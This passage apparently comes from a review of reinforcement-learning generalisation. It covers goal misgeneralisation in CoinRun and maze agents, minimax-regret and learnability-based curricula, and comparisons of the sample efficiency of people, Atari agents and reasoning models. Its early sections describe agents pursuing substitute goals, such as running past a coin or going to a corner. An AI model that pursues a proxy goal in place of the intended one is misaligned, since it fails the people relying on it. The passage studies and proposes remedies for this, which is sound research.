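The table below compares the method with simpler ones. The error (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far the predicted probabilities are from the observed ones, and zero is a perfect match.

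| Method | Fitted to all agents | Tested on held-out training sequences | Fitted to one-goal agents, tested on two-goal agents | Fitted without distracting objects, tested with them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latent policy gradients | 0.151 | 0.153 | 0.185 | 0.154 |
| Same method, ignoring the order of goals | 0.153 | 0.155 | 0.202 | 0.158 |
| Same method, using only the last goal | 0.204 | 0.207 | 0.264 | 0.190 |
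| Equal probability for every outcome | 0.368 | 0.368 | 0.378 | 0.366 |

The error barely rises on held-out training sequences, so the method has not just memorised the agents used to fit it. Using only the last goal increases the error by about a third, so earlier goals matter too. The order of the goals matters much less.

When fitted to all agents, the method predicted which object an agent would reach more often in 87.7% of clear cases. Accuracy fell to 79.0% when the researchers considered only the relative shares of the two objects, ignoring how often the agent reached neither. All the agents used the same network design and training algorithm, and the researchers trained each one with only one random seed.

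### A goal or a preference for certain features

When an agent moves towards red objects, the more cautious description is that its network has learned to respond to certain features, which happen to guide it towards them. Saying that the agent "pursues" red objects may suggest that it has a goal in much the same sense as a person does.

Experiments with yellow lines support the cautious description. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then made it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. The agent chose the gem in 89% of 102 tests, which suggests that it preferred colour to shape. Brown and Young usually found the opposite.

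*Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes a similar experiment with 100 agents that differed only in their random seeds. Given a green line and a yellow gem, many agents preferred the line and others the gem. Computer images represent yellow as a mixture of red and green. Agents that had learned to detect the original yellow line mainly by its green component preferred the green line, while those that had relied on the red component preferred the yellow gem. Describing an agent's goal as "yellow things" or "lines" would miss this dependence on red or green.

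Brown and Young's result may differ partly because, in their mazes, red, green and blue objects each appeared in only one part of the image. They also used only one seed per agent, which is more of a concern given the variation between seeds, although their many combinations of goals partly compensate for it.

Their own results suggest that separate preferences for colours and shapes explain most of the agents' choices. They fitted two kinds of description directly to each agent's choices. The lowest possible error was 0.125 when they added separate values for colour and shape, and 0.092 when they gave every object its own score. Compared with assuming that all choices are equally likely, the separate values reduce the error by about 88% as much as the individual scores do. Some of the remaining difference could come from preferences for particular combinations, but individual scores also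 have more than twice as many adjustable numbers, which makes a closer fit easier.

It is also reasonable to use the word "goal", because an agent needs more than a preference for crosses to get around the walls of a new maze. It has to combine that preference with a flexible ability to navigate, and calling the cross its goal summarises the result. Langosco and colleagues tried to make this idea precise by asking whether an agent's path is more probable if the agent is trying to reach a particular place or if it is following a rule that links each observation to an action. They classify the behaviour as goal-directed in the first case.

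The researchers tested this on artificial paths through a grid. They calculated a 99.99% probability of goal-directed behaviour for paths to the place where the goal used to be, but 7% for paths that wandered at random until they met a memorised route. The result depends partly on the rules allowed in the second explanation. These rules could use only the type of cell directly ahead, so they were poorly suited to explaining a direct walk to a distant cell. The researchers also say that the calculation quickly becomes impractical in large environments.

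*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* uses a stronger idea, the *internally represented goal*. This could be a learned model of the reward in an agent that plans, or another representation that plays a similar role in a model-free agent. Behaviour alone can't establish that such a representation exists. The CoinRun agent that ran through the wall may have learned to keep moving right while avoiding obstacles, without representing any destination. There is more direct evidence in a study by Mini and colleagues (2023), cited by Brown and Young, that looked inside a maze-solving network and found what they describe as "motivational-circuits".

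For most of these experiments, the behavioural sense of "goal" is enough. It distinguishes running past a coin from falling into a pit, but a description in terms of features may better predict what the agent will do next.

### Preventing goal misgeneralisation

Moving a few coins worked in CoinRun because the researchers already knew that the coin's position was the problem. In a more complex environment, they may not know which features to vary. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) proposes training on the levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best achievable return.

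Suppose a mouse must find cheese in a maze, and the cheese is in the top-left corner in 99% of training levels. If returns range from 0 to 1, a mouse that always goes to the corner loses at most 0.01 on average. Training that stops within 0.01 of the best average return may therefore produce this mouse. The paper proves more generally that a policy that fully pursues a substitute goal, such as reaching the corner, can count as nearly optimal if the share of levels where the substitute and intended goals require different behaviour is no larger than the training's margin of error. Ordinary training can therefore produce goal misgeneralisation, though the proof doesn't show that it will.

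*Minimax regret* training instead looks for the policy with the smallest worst-case regret over all the levels. The corner-seeking mouse has high regret whenever the cheese is elsewhere, however rare those levels are. An adversary that searches for high regret will keep choosing those levels until the mouse learns to go to the cheese. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if a policy's worst-case regret is within ε of the minimum, its expected return is within ε of the best possible on any mix of the available levels. Their main proof assumes the agent can observe everything about the level, so one policy can be optimal in every level and the minimum worst-case regret is zero.

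The guarantee covers only levels that the adversary can produce. It assumes that the reward is correct even in rare levels and that training gets close to the minimum, which real methods may not do.

To test the idea, the researchers trained agents in three kinds of maze and varied the share of levels that distinguished the intended goal from the substitute. With ordinary training on randomly drawn levels, agents pursued the wrong goal until this share reached about 10% in two kinds of maze and 1% in the third. In CoinRun 2% was enough, so the share needed varies between environments.

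Regret-based training usually worked with a much smaller share of levels that separated the two goals. When the cheese was normally in the corner, every regret-based method tested generalised correctly with 1% of these levels. The strongest method, ACCEL, replays levels with high regret and also makes small edits to levels. Given the exact best return for each level, it was robust in all three environments even when only 0.001% of the original levels separated the goals. When none did, it could succeed only if its edits could create levels that did.

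Researchers can't usually calculate the best possible return in a complex environment. In a maze with keys and chests, ACCEL did worse than ordinary training when it had to estimate that return from the agent's own attempts. The agents trained mostly in mazes with 3 keys and 10 chests, but the test mazes had 10 keys and 3 chests. With only 3 chests, an agent seldom earned a high return by chance, so ACCEL could underestimate how much better the agent could have done.

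*Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studies agents that propose targets and then plan how to reach them. It argues that learning to reject unreachable targets should reduce both loss of skill and goal misgeneralisation. But a check on reachability alone would not reject a wrong target that is easy to reach, such as the end of a CoinRun level.

A readable policy can reveal a problem before the agent enters a new environment. In *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026), an agent with a decision tree as its policy learned to reach a goal in an environment where the goal was always in the top-right corner and the lava never moved. The tree showed that the agent had learned a solution specific to this layout, and tests with the goal and lava elsewhere confirmed it. The paper presents this as goal misgeneralisation, but the agent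 got stuck in the new layouts, so by Shah and colleagues' definition it may have lost its skill instead.

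## How much experience agents and people need

The CoinRun agents that ran past the coin had practised for 200 million steps, and the Atari agents that failed after a change of colour had played for 200 million frames. People pick up such games much faster. A learner's *sample efficiency* is how little interaction with the environment it needs to reach a given level of skill. To compare the sample efficiency of agents and people, we first need to measure their experience in the same units.

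At 60 frames a second, 200 million Atari frames take about 926 hours to play, or almost 39 days without a break. One leading agent trained on 100 billion frames, which *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari* (2021) converts to 52.7 years of play, longer than Atari games had existed.

### People's first fifteen minutes

In *Human Learning in Atari* (2017), Tsividis, Pouncy and colleagues recruited people online to play one of four Atari games for at least 15 minutes. They told participants which keys to use and left them to work out the rest. They compared the participants with Double DQN (DDQN), an improved version of DQN. They chose two games that people play better than a fully trained DDQN agent and two that the agent plays better.

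People did better than random play within the first minute. In all four games, they took a few minutes to pass the score that DDQN reached after 115 hours. In Frostbite and Venture, they also passed the score it reached after 920 hours. In three of the games, they reached the level of a professional games tester within 15 minutes.

The learning curves show each participant's best score so far, which cannot fall, so they make people look somewhat better than they were. The researchers also call the comparison unfair because people already have a working visual system, while DDQN has to learn to process visual input.

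In a second experiment, groups of about 70 people played Frostbite. Their first-episode scores averaged 356 in the ordinary game, 417 when the birds, fish and other animals were blurred, 1,144 after watching a competent player for 86 seconds, and 1,848 after reading the manual. Without help, people needed about five minutes to score 1,000. The manual describes the objects and the goal but gives no sequence of moves to copy, so its readers probably used it to understand how the game works.

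### The two-hour Atari test

The *Atari 100k* test measures what agents can learn from a similarly small amount of play. An agent gets 100,000 actions in each of 26 games. The standard setup repeats every action for four frames, so the agent plays 400,000 frames, or about 1.85 hours. Researchers convert each score into a *human-normalised score*, which *JEDI* (2026) uses in its standard form:

human-normalised score = (S_agent − S_random) / (S_human − S_random)

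A result of 0 matches random play and 1 matches the human reference. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) describes that reference as a fixed set of scores from a professional player. This player was also the tester in the 2017 comparison and practised each game for two hours, so the agent and the tester had similar amounts of practice. Other people may do much worse. The tester scored 30.5 in Breakout, while the online players in the 2025 study of altered games averaged 8.

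An agent's average score also depends on whether it is a mean or a median. *NASDAQ* (2026) lists scores for DreamerV3, a model-based agent, of 82 in Boxing (683% of human level), 1,118 in Alien (13%) and 97 in Amidar (5%). The mean of these percentages is 234% and the median is 13%.

*Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2021) introduced EfficientZero, the first agent to pass human level on this test. Its mean score was 194.3% and its median 109.0%. DQN needed 500 times as much play to reach a mean of 220% and a median of 96%. EfficientZero learns a world model and uses it to search through possible sequences of actions before each move.

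Later agents improved on this result. *EfficientZero V2* (2024) reports higher scores than the original, and *Accurate and Efficient World Modeling with Masked Latent Transformers* (2025) still names it as the best agent on the test. In *Mixture-of-World Models* (2026), a single model covering all the games reached 110.4% of human level.

Model-free agents have also become much more efficient. BBF ("Bigger, Better, Faster", 2023) passed human level by using a larger network and learning more from each step of play. In *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale* (2026), Feigenbaum, Krylov and Fox trained five BBF networks together and averaged their value estimates. This raised the average of the middle half of the results from 0.84 to 0.96. To save computing power, they trained both the ensemble and the single-network version with fewer updates per step than BBF uses at its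 best. These papers report different kinds of average, so their results can't be ranked together.

On this test, the best agents now match or exceed a person with two hours of practice, at least on average. But the 26 games don't require advanced exploration or memory, so the test leaves out some of the games that are hardest for agents.

### Why trial and error is slow

An agent such as DQN explores by occasionally replacing its preferred action with a random one. This works if a reward is a few moves away. But if the first reward requires 20 correct moves in a row, each chosen from five actions, a random player would succeed about once in 95 trillion attempts. Most games allow more than one route, so the real odds are better, but they still fall quickly as the route gets longer.

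Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game about exploring rooms and collecting keys, is the best-known example of a game with rare rewards. *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (2026) gives scores after 200 million frames for several agents, including a new one called Wayfarer. The table shows three games with rare rewards.

| Game | Person | DQN | DreamerV3 | Wayfarer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
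| Montezuma's Revenge | 4,753 | 0 | 2,524 | 5,108 |
| Private Eye | 69,571 | 122 | 39,990 | 40,468 |
| Pitfall | 6,464 | −86 | −0.1 | −2.5 |

Wayfarer beats the human reference score in Montezuma's Revenge after 926 hours of play, but no agent in the comparison earns a positive score in Pitfall.

A second problem with sparse reward is that an agent learning only from reward has little to learn from, even when it plays a lot. Each step provides a single number, which is usually zero. EfficientZero learns more from each step by also predicting what will happen next. It encodes the current screen as a list of at least a few hundred numbers, predicts how an action will change the list, then compares its prediction with the encoding of the next screen. It can use the error in every number to correct its world model, whether or not it scored.

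EfficientZero also predicts the total reward over several steps. In Pong, it is hard to predict the exact frame in which a player will lose a point, but easy to see that a player who doesn't move will miss the ball soon. Predicting the total avoids treating a small timing error as a serious mistake.

The third cause is the size of each update. A neural network uses the same weights in many situations, so a large change after one experience can damage what it has learned from others. Training therefore makes many small changes. If each update moved an estimate 1% of the remaining distance to the right value, the agent would need 69 updates to get halfway there. A person whose game character dies after touching a yellow square may avoid yellow squares from then on.

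Agents can replay stored experience to make more updates without playing more. DQN makes one update every four steps, while BBF works best with eight updates per step. Repeating the same data so often encourages overfitting, so BBF periodically resets part of its network. Enlarging the network doesn't solve the problem by itself. When Feigenbaum and colleagues made BBF about five times larger without other changes, its score fell from 0.84 to 0.72.

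### What people already know

People also begin with knowledge that most agents lack. In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) measured how much this knowledge helps by keeping players from using it. They built a platform game in which the player must climb ladders, avoid spikes and enemies, fetch a key and reach a door. They made other versions that looked different but had the same structure, reward and shortest solution. A different group of 120 people played each version, and they were told nothing about the goal.

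| Change to the game | Minutes to finish | Deaths | Different states visited |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.8 | 3.3 | 3,011 |
| Ladders need an unusual series of key presses | 3.6 | 6 | 5,942 |
| Plain coloured blocks replace objects | 4.3 | 11.1 | 7,205 |
| Empty space looks like platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 | 7,031 |
| Objects have misleading appearances, such as ice cream for spikes | 6.1 | 13.7 | 9,400 |
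| Empty space is disguised and no two platforms or ladders look alike | 7.6 | 14.8 | 11,715 |
| Plain blocks replace objects and decoy blocks surround them | 7.7 | 20.2 | 12,232 |
| All visual knowledge of objects removed | 20 | 40 | About 27,000 |

Turning the game on its side or reversing the arrow keys increased the time to about 3 minutes. Many players gave up on the final version, even though the researchers more than doubled the pay, so the average of 20 minutes may understate its difficulty.

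When objects became plain blocks, people no longer knew what to fetch first. Almost everyone reached the key before the door in the original game, but only 42 of 120 did so in the plain version. Once decoys were added, people also could no longer assume that anything that stood out was worth investigating.

Dubey and colleagues conclude that the most important prior is that distinct objects are worth exploring, followed by the prior that similar things behave alike. The table gives only weak support for this order. The versions that removed these two priors had already removed something else, so we need to compare the additional delays. Decoys added 3.4 minutes to the plain-block version. Making every platform look different added 2.9 minutes, the same as disguising empty space had added.

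The changes might also have slowed people down by making the screen harder to read. To check, the researchers trained a curiosity-driven agent on versions of a smaller game. Hiding the meaning of objects, surrounding them with decoys or disguising empty space made no significant difference to the agent. It needed nearly twice as many steps when similar things looked different, probably because its convolutional network treats matching patterns alike.

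Tsividis and colleagues found in 2017 that blurring objects made no significant difference in Frostbite, which seems to conflict with this result. But the igloo, ice and water stayed recognisable, and knowing about real birds doesn't help much in a game where birds push the player around. Recognising a key and a door helps far more in working out what to do. The Frostbite scores also varied so much that the experiment could have missed a moderate effect.

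Agents' lack of visual knowledge explains only part of the gap between them and people. In a simple version of the platform game, people needed about 3,000 key presses with the normal graphics and 6,500 with unfamiliar textures. The agent needed about 4 million in either case, roughly 600 times as many as people needed with the unfamiliar textures. People still had other advantages, including knowledge of gravity, controls and how games usually work.

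Prior knowledge can also mislead people. In another small game, 30 people went straight to a princess and missed rewards hidden elsewhere, because reaching her ended the game. An agent that moved at random earned almost four times as much.

### Learning the rules explicitly

An agent might learn faster if it started with some of this general knowledge and tried to work out the game's rules. *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning* (Tsividis, Loula and colleagues, 2021) describes such an agent, called EMPA. It receives a list of objects and their positions, so it doesn't have to interpret an image, and then repeats the following cycle.

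1. It considers possible descriptions of the game. A description states how each type of object moves, what happens when two types touch, and how the player wins or loses.
2. It uses Bayesian inference to favour descriptions that explain what has happened so far.
3. It looks for contacts that would teach it something, such as touching a type of object it has not touched before.
4. It simulates the game under the most probable description and searches for actions that lead to an informative contact or a win. It gives itself extra reward for reaching subgoals, such as picking up a key, and for moving closer to them.
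5. It acts, observes the result and updates its description.

One event can change such an agent's beliefs dramatically. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that it gives a 5% probability to "yellow kills the player" and 95% to "yellow is harmless". It touches yellow and dies. The first rule predicts this with certainty, while the second gives it a probability of 0.1%, because something else might have killed the player. The probability that yellow kills is now

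(0.05 × 1) / (0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 0.001) ≈ 0.98

In the experiments, EMPA and people usually touched deadly objects only a handful of times, while DDQN touched them hundreds or thousands of times before learning to avoid them.

The researchers compared EMPA, DDQN and 300 people on 90 simple games with four to six levels each. They displayed every object as a coloured square, so its appearance gave no clue about what it did. They measured efficiency as

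(levels completed / levels in the game) × (levels completed / steps taken)

EMPA was between a tenth and ten times as efficient as people in 79 games. DDQN was more than 100 times less efficient than people in 67 games and more than 10,000 times less efficient in 22. The efficiency formula counts completed levels twice, which widens the gap when an agent gets stuck early. But the difference is also large when measured in steps alone. In a puzzle game called Bait, EMPA solved all five levels in fewer than 1,000 steps, while DDQN took 250,000 to solve two.

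With random instead of planned exploration, EMPA could still learn rules but failed in many games. So it had to use its knowledge of what rules are possible to decide what to try, as well as to learn the rules.

People can also learn from advice, which Colas, Mills and colleagues (2025), in *Language and Experience*, added to this approach. Their agent keeps 20 candidate sets of rules, or theories. It judges a theory T from its experience E and any advice L:

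P(T | E, L) ∝ P(E | T) × P(L | T) × P(T)

The last term favours theories with fewer rules. To estimate P(E | T), the agent replays its actions in a simulation of each theory and checks how often the simulation produces what really happened. To estimate P(L | T), a language model calculates the probability that someone who believed the theory would write that advice. For example, someone who thinks yellow is deadly is more likely to write "Avoid yellow". The agent also uses the language model to suggest rules that fit the advice. When deciding what to explore, it favours contacts for which its 20 theories predict different outcomes.

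The agent and 120 people played ten games with four levels each. Without advice, the agent solved all ten games within ten lives, and the median participant solved nine. DDQN solved no levels. An agent that used the language model Llama 3.1 70B without explicit theories solved no levels in seven games and at most one level in each of the other three.

Written advice from earlier players reduced the median number of attempts from 4 to 2.25 for people and from 2.5 to 1.25 for the agent. It helped least in games that depended on quick reactions. Bad advice could discourage exploration. When one player wrongly warned that green blocks were dangerous, both the person and the agent who received the warning avoided the blocks for three episodes.

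Both agents have an important advantage because they search for rules in the same language the researchers used to write the games. They could fail on a game whose rules can't be expressed in that language. Their results show that the right prior knowledge can make learning very fast, but not how an agent would acquire that knowledge.

### Reasoning models on the same kind of game

Language models acquire broad knowledge before they play a particular game. *Reason to Play* (Botos, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested eight reasoning models, which are language models trained to work through a problem in writing before answering. Much of that training typically uses reinforcement learning on mathematics and programming tasks.

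The study reused recordings of 32 people who had each played six games in a brain scanner. Every game had nine levels, and later levels introduced new objects or rules. People played each level for 60 seconds and saw the game as coloured squares. The models received the same information as text, including each object's colour and position, plus some general hints about grid games. The models had to win a level twice in a row before moving on. Their weights stayed fixed, so they could learn only from earlier observations and reasoning kept in the conversation.

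For example, one model's written reasoning shows that it began a game based on Zelda by working out which object it controlled. It pressed "up", saw the dark blue object move up and concluded that this was the player. After its first win, it inferred that it had to carry the orange object to the green one. Later, it died when it touched a gold object and began to treat gold as dangerous.

The table gives the average success rate over the games, and the average of each game's median number of steps to a first win.

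| Player | Levels solved | Steps to first win |
|---|---|---|
| People | 76% | 73 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 87% | 71 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 85% | 65 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 80% | 78 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 50% | 61 |
| EfficientZero V2 | 80% | 173 |
| EMPA | 54% | 312 |
| DDQN | 47% | 4,657 |

DDQN needed 64 times as many steps as people. EfficientZero appears much closer at 173 steps, but that count probably leaves out its earlier training on three easier levels that the researchers had designed for each game. When the researchers included those levels and compared the full distributions of step counts, EfficientZero was slightly further from people than DDQN, and DeepSeek V4-Pro was the closest.

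The success rates for the reasoning models look better than they should because they seem to exclude levels that a model never reached after getting stuck earlier. Of all the levels, DeepSeek V3.2 solved 65% and Qwen3.5-9B solved only 11%, compared with 75% for people. The step counts also cover only levels that the player solved, so a weak model can look fast by solving only easy ones. People's step counts have a similar bias, because levels that took a person more than 60 seconds counted as failures and were excluded.

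The best models found solutions about as quickly as people did, but solved fewer levels. They did well at Bait and Zelda and much worse at Lemmings, in which the player must guide other characters to safety. They relied heavily on written reasoning. When the researchers turned it off, DeepSeek V3.2 solved 18% of the levels instead of 65%.

People also improved more after their first win. They needed a median of 32 steps for each later win on the same level, while the reasoning models needed between 45 and 88. Some models repeated their first winning route exactly, including its detours, though the DeepSeek models rarely did.

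These games are slow and simple, and the models don't have to interpret images. *AtariBench* (2026) tested models that can process images, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, on real Atari screens. Agents trained specifically on the game came first in 14 of the 16 games that allowed a comparison. Those agents had already practised their games, so the comparison measures skill rather than learning speed.

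### Comparison with brain activity

Botos and colleagues also asked whether the models represent a game in a similar way to people. They used recordings of 21 of the participants from functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which detects changes in blood oxygen that accompany brain activity.

The researchers gave each model the same observations a person had seen, then recorded the activity inside its network. They trained a statistical model on two thirds of the levels to predict the person's brain activity from the network's activity, and tested it on the rest. The analysis separated out the brain activity that could be predicted from button presses, the time, and which game and level the person was playing.

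Predictions from the best reasoning models correlated with activity in visual areas of the brain at about 0.07 to 0.10, while those from the best reinforcement learning agent correlated at below 0.015. The reasoning models also did better in every other group of regions, but by smaller margins. A correlation of 0.10 accounts for only about 1% of the variation, although brain recordings are noisy and studies of people listening to stories have found similar correlations.

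Training clearly mattered, because networks with random weights predicted brain activity six to seven times less well than trained ones. Shuffling the observations also made the predictions much worse.

The results suggest some similarity in how people and models represent the current scene, but they don't show that the models learn or plan as people do. The researchers cleared the conversation after each observation and recorded each model's activity before it wrote any reasoning. Neither telling a model the game's rules nor removing most of the recent history made much difference. The model that best predicted brain activity, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, was not the best player. EMPA's poor result is weak evidence about its planning, because the researchers compared only its representation of the rules.

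### What counts as experience

Standard Atari agents start from random weights, while adults bring years of experience to a new game. At 16 waking hours a day, a 20-year-old has been awake for about 117,000 hours. If that time counts as training, the person has had 126 times as much experience as an agent that has played for 926 hours. But the person can use that experience in every new game, whereas the agent needs another 926 hours for each one, so the agent's total would exceed the person's after about 126 games.

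Evolution's contribution is even harder to quantify. Dubey and colleagues cite evidence that infants have a basic notion of objects by two months, before they have had much chance to learn it. In their 2021 paper, Tsividis and colleagues take what people inherit from evolution, development and culture as a starting point. They aim to explain how an adult learns a new game, which they say DDQN was never meant to do. On that view, the steps an adult takes in the new game are the right thing to count. Comparing learning algorithms would require giving both learners the same starting knowledge, which none of these experiments does completely.

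The experiments show that starting knowledge matters. People became 11 times slower without their visual knowledge of objects, and EMPA came close to people's efficiency when researchers supplied knowledge about how games work. But EMPA also explores and plans differently from DDQN, so its advantage over DDQN doesn't come from knowledge alone.

For language models, the main question is whether to count pretraining as experience. General knowledge of keys and doors resembles what people bring to a game, but a model may also have read about the test game itself. The rules of the games in *Reason to Play* are available online. Replacing names with colours makes the games harder to recognise but can't rule out prior knowledge of them. The 2021 study excluded people who said they had played a game before, but researchers can't rely on a language model to report this accurately.

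There are also several ways to count experience in the game itself. *Reason to Play* counts actions, as does ARC-AGI-3, another test of unfamiliar games. Counting actions makes sense when each one is risky or uses a lot of resources, but it leaves out thinking time. The Zelda-playing model wrote more than 12,000 characters before its first move while the game stood still, whereas people had to play in real time.

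Counting computation can change which method looks more efficient. Feigenbaum and colleagues' five-network agent scored higher than BBF with the same amount of play, but required eight times as much computation. *Accurate and Efficient World Modeling with Masked Latent Transformers* reports that three model-based agents needed 17, 27 and 75 hours on a graphics card to learn from less than two hours of Breakout. The extra computation may be worthwhile for a robot that wears out with use, but playing more may be better in a simulator that takes little computation to run.

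The usual step counts leave out the experience used for tuning. Botos and colleagues tried 256 combinations of settings per game for both DDQN and EfficientZero, then used the best one for their results. Their step counts exclude the other runs, even though the researchers used those runs to choose the final agent's settings.

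## Training on varied environments

Varied training removes a shortcut by making it less rewarding than the intended solution. Nothing in training discouraged the Pong agents from relying on the opponent's paddle. If the opponent had stood still in some of the training games, the agents would have lost points by following its paddle, and training would have pushed them towards following the ball.

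Varying the environments works only if the shortcut fails often enough in training, as the experiments with moved coins and cheese showed. The variation must also affect the feature that the shortcut depends on. Changing the colours in every CoinRun level would not stop an agent from running past the coin, because running to the right works whatever the colours are.

### Random variation

The simplest way to add variety is *domain randomisation*. The researcher chooses features to vary, such as colours, friction and object mass, then sets a range for each and draws new values at random for every episode. Tobin and colleagues used this method in 2017 to transfer neural networks from simulation to the real world. The researcher doesn't need to know the exact friction of a real floor if the policy works across a range that includes it.

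Many random levels are useless for training. In *Kinetix*, Matthews, Beukman and colleagues (2024) generated tens of millions of random physics puzzles, most of which were either trivial or unsolvable. An agent learns from reward by comparing attempts that went well with attempts that went badly, so it learns little from a level where it always succeeds or always fails.

Trivial levels are fairly easy to remove. Matthews and colleagues discarded any level that was solved when the agent did nothing. Impossible levels are harder to recognise, because an agent that keeps failing may just need more training.

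### Choosing levels by regret

An automatic curriculum chooses training levels to suit the agent's current ability. An adversary can pick the levels where the agent scores lowest, but it then tends to pick impossible ones. Picking levels with high regret, the gap between the best possible score and the agent's score, avoids this problem. If no policy can score above 0 on a level, an agent that scores 0 there has no regret.

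Researchers seldom know the best achievable return, so they must estimate regret. PAIRED, a method from 2020, does this by training one network to generate levels while two others learn to play them. The estimated regret is the second player's return minus the first player's. If the second player solves a maze and the first doesn't, the maze must be solvable and the first player still has something to learn. The generator's reward is the estimated regret, so it learns to produce such mazes.

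Prioritized Level Replay (PLR) creates levels at random instead of training a generator. To find the useful ones, it scores each level by estimated regret and replays those with high scores (Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues, 2024, *No Regrets*).

1. Decide at random whether to try a new level or replay a stored one.
2. For a new level, generate it at random, let the agent play it and estimate the agent's regret. Store the level if the estimate is high enough.
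3. For a replay, choose a stored level, train the agent on it and update the estimate.
4. Return to step 1 with the updated agent.

In the original version, the agent also learns from the new levels in step 2. In a later "robust" version, it learns only from replays.

Estimates go out of date as the agent improves, so PLR also favours levels that it has not replayed recently. Güzel, Jackson and colleagues (2025), in *Imagined Autocurricula*, give the rule as

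P(level) = (1 − ρ) × P_score(level) + ρ × P_staleness(level)

The chance that a level is replayed next is a weighted average of two probabilities. The first is higher for levels with high estimated regret, and the second is higher for levels that have gone longest without being played. The second has weight ρ, so with ρ = 0.1, a level with probabilities of 4% and 1% has a 3.7% chance of being the next replay.

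ACCEL adds an editing step to this loop. It changes a high-scoring level, for example by adding a wall to a maze, and stores the new version if it also scores highly. Simple levels can gradually become complex as the agent improves.

### When estimated regret is wrong

PLR and ACCEL usually estimate regret in one of two ways. *Maximum Monte Carlo* subtracts the return the agent predicts at each step from the highest return it has earned on the level, then averages the differences over the episode. *Positive value loss* averages the amounts by which results exceeded the agent's predictions, counting any shortfall as zero. Both estimates depend on how well the agent can predict its own return.

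Rutherford and colleagues tested these estimates in a simulated navigation task, where a robot detects nearby obstacles with a laser scanner and can't see the whole map. They collected 2,500 levels with success rates spread evenly from 0 to 1. Maximum Monte Carlo correlated slightly with the agent's success rate, but not with whether a level was at the edge of the agent's ability. Positive value loss did a little better, but was so noisy that it also prioritized levels the agent had already mastered.

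The paper's abstract makes the stronger claim that the estimates correlate with success rate instead of regret. This analysis used one trained agent in one environment, so the size of the problem elsewhere is uncertain. Maximum Monte Carlo gives a low estimate on a level the agent has never solved, even if a better agent could solve it, because the agent's highest return there is zero.

The researchers propose a simpler score, which they call *learnability*:

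learnability = p(1 − p)

Here p is the agent's success rate on the level. The first factor is the chance that an attempt gives the agent a success to learn from, and the second is the room for improvement. The score is highest at p = 0.5, where the agent's results vary most.

The table uses made-up numbers to compare the scores on four levels, where success earns 1 and failure earns 0. In this example, the agent sees so little of each level that it always predicts a return of 0.4.

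| Level | p | True regret | Maximum Monte Carlo | p(1 − p) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible | 0 | 0 | −0.4 | 0 |
| Possible, but never solved | 0 | 1 | −0.4 | 0 |
| Solved half the time | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.25 |
| Nearly mastered | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.6 | 0.0475 |

Maximum Monte Carlo gives the half-solved level and the nearly mastered one the same priority, while p(1 − p) gives the half-solved level more than five times the score of the other. But p(1 − p) gives the same score of zero to an impossible level and to a possible one that the agent always fails, even though true regret is highest for the second kind.

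This could matter for goal misgeneralisation, because if the corner-seeking mouse never finds cheese outside the corner by accident, p(1 − p) is zero on the levels it most needs to practise.

Rutherford and colleagues turned the score into a training method called Sampling for Learnability (SFL). With its default settings, SFL tests the agent on 5,000 random levels and keeps the 1,000 with the highest scores. For the next 50 updates, half of the training levels come from this set and half are random. SFL then tests the agent again and selects a new set. The success rates behind the scores are estimates too. If the agent's true success rate on a level is 5%, ten attempts all fail about 60% of the time, and the level then scores zero.

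To compare methods, the researchers generated 10,000 random but solvable levels and found the ones on which each agent did worst. They then ran each agent again on its worst levels, in case some of its failures were bad luck. In the single-robot task, all the methods had similar average success over the full set, but SFL did better on the hardest levels. SFL also beat PLR, ACCEL and domain randomisation when several robots shared a map, where the regret-based methods failed to improve on random levels.

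A further test suggests that the problem was the estimates of regret, not regret itself. In the single-robot task, the researchers told another method which levels were solvable and had it choose among them by 1 − p, where p is the agent's success rate. This score closely matches true regret when success earns 1, and the method performed about as well as SFL. When the researchers also allowed impossible levels, the method did badly with the same score, because impossible levels have the highest 1 − p. ACCEL's trouble with estimated returns in the maze with keys and chests fits this explanation.

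SFL requires an environment that behaves the same way each time and a result that is either success or failure. Its extra test runs also take time, although fast simulators keep that time short.

### Random physics puzzles

The puzzles in *Kinetix* are a demanding test of such curricula because they differ from one another far more than the levels of a single game do. Each is a two-dimensional scene built from circles, polygons, joints and thrusters. The agent controls the motors and thrusters, and must make a green shape touch a blue one without touching anything red. The reward is 1 for success and −1 for touching red, plus small rewards for bringing the green and blue shapes closer together. The same parts and rules can represent a walking robot, a pinball table or a lunar lander.

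Matthews and colleagues trained agents with PPO for 5 billion steps on random puzzles selected with SFL. At the speeds they report, this takes between 35 and 70 hours on one GPU, depending on the size of the puzzles. They then tested the agents, without further training, on 74 hand-designed puzzles divided into small, medium and large.

The agents solved most of the small puzzles and some of the medium ones. On the large puzzles, they improved slowly and unevenly. One reason may be that more of the large random puzzles are impossible, which leaves less useful practice. SFL beat purely random selection of training levels at every puzzle size. On the large puzzles, an agent trained on randomly selected levels did worse than one that acted at random. PLR and ACCEL did not significantly improve on random selection on the medium and large puzzles.

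General training also helped agents learn particular puzzles later. In one, a car must first drive away from its target to gain enough speed to jump a gap. An agent trained only on this puzzle never reached the target in 1 billion steps. The general agent reached it in about 5% of attempts without having seen the puzzle before, and succeeded reliably after a little more training. Only 2 of the 74 puzzles were unsolved without general training but learnable with it. On another large puzzle, the pretrained agent learned more slowly than one that started from scratch.

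### Adapting with memory

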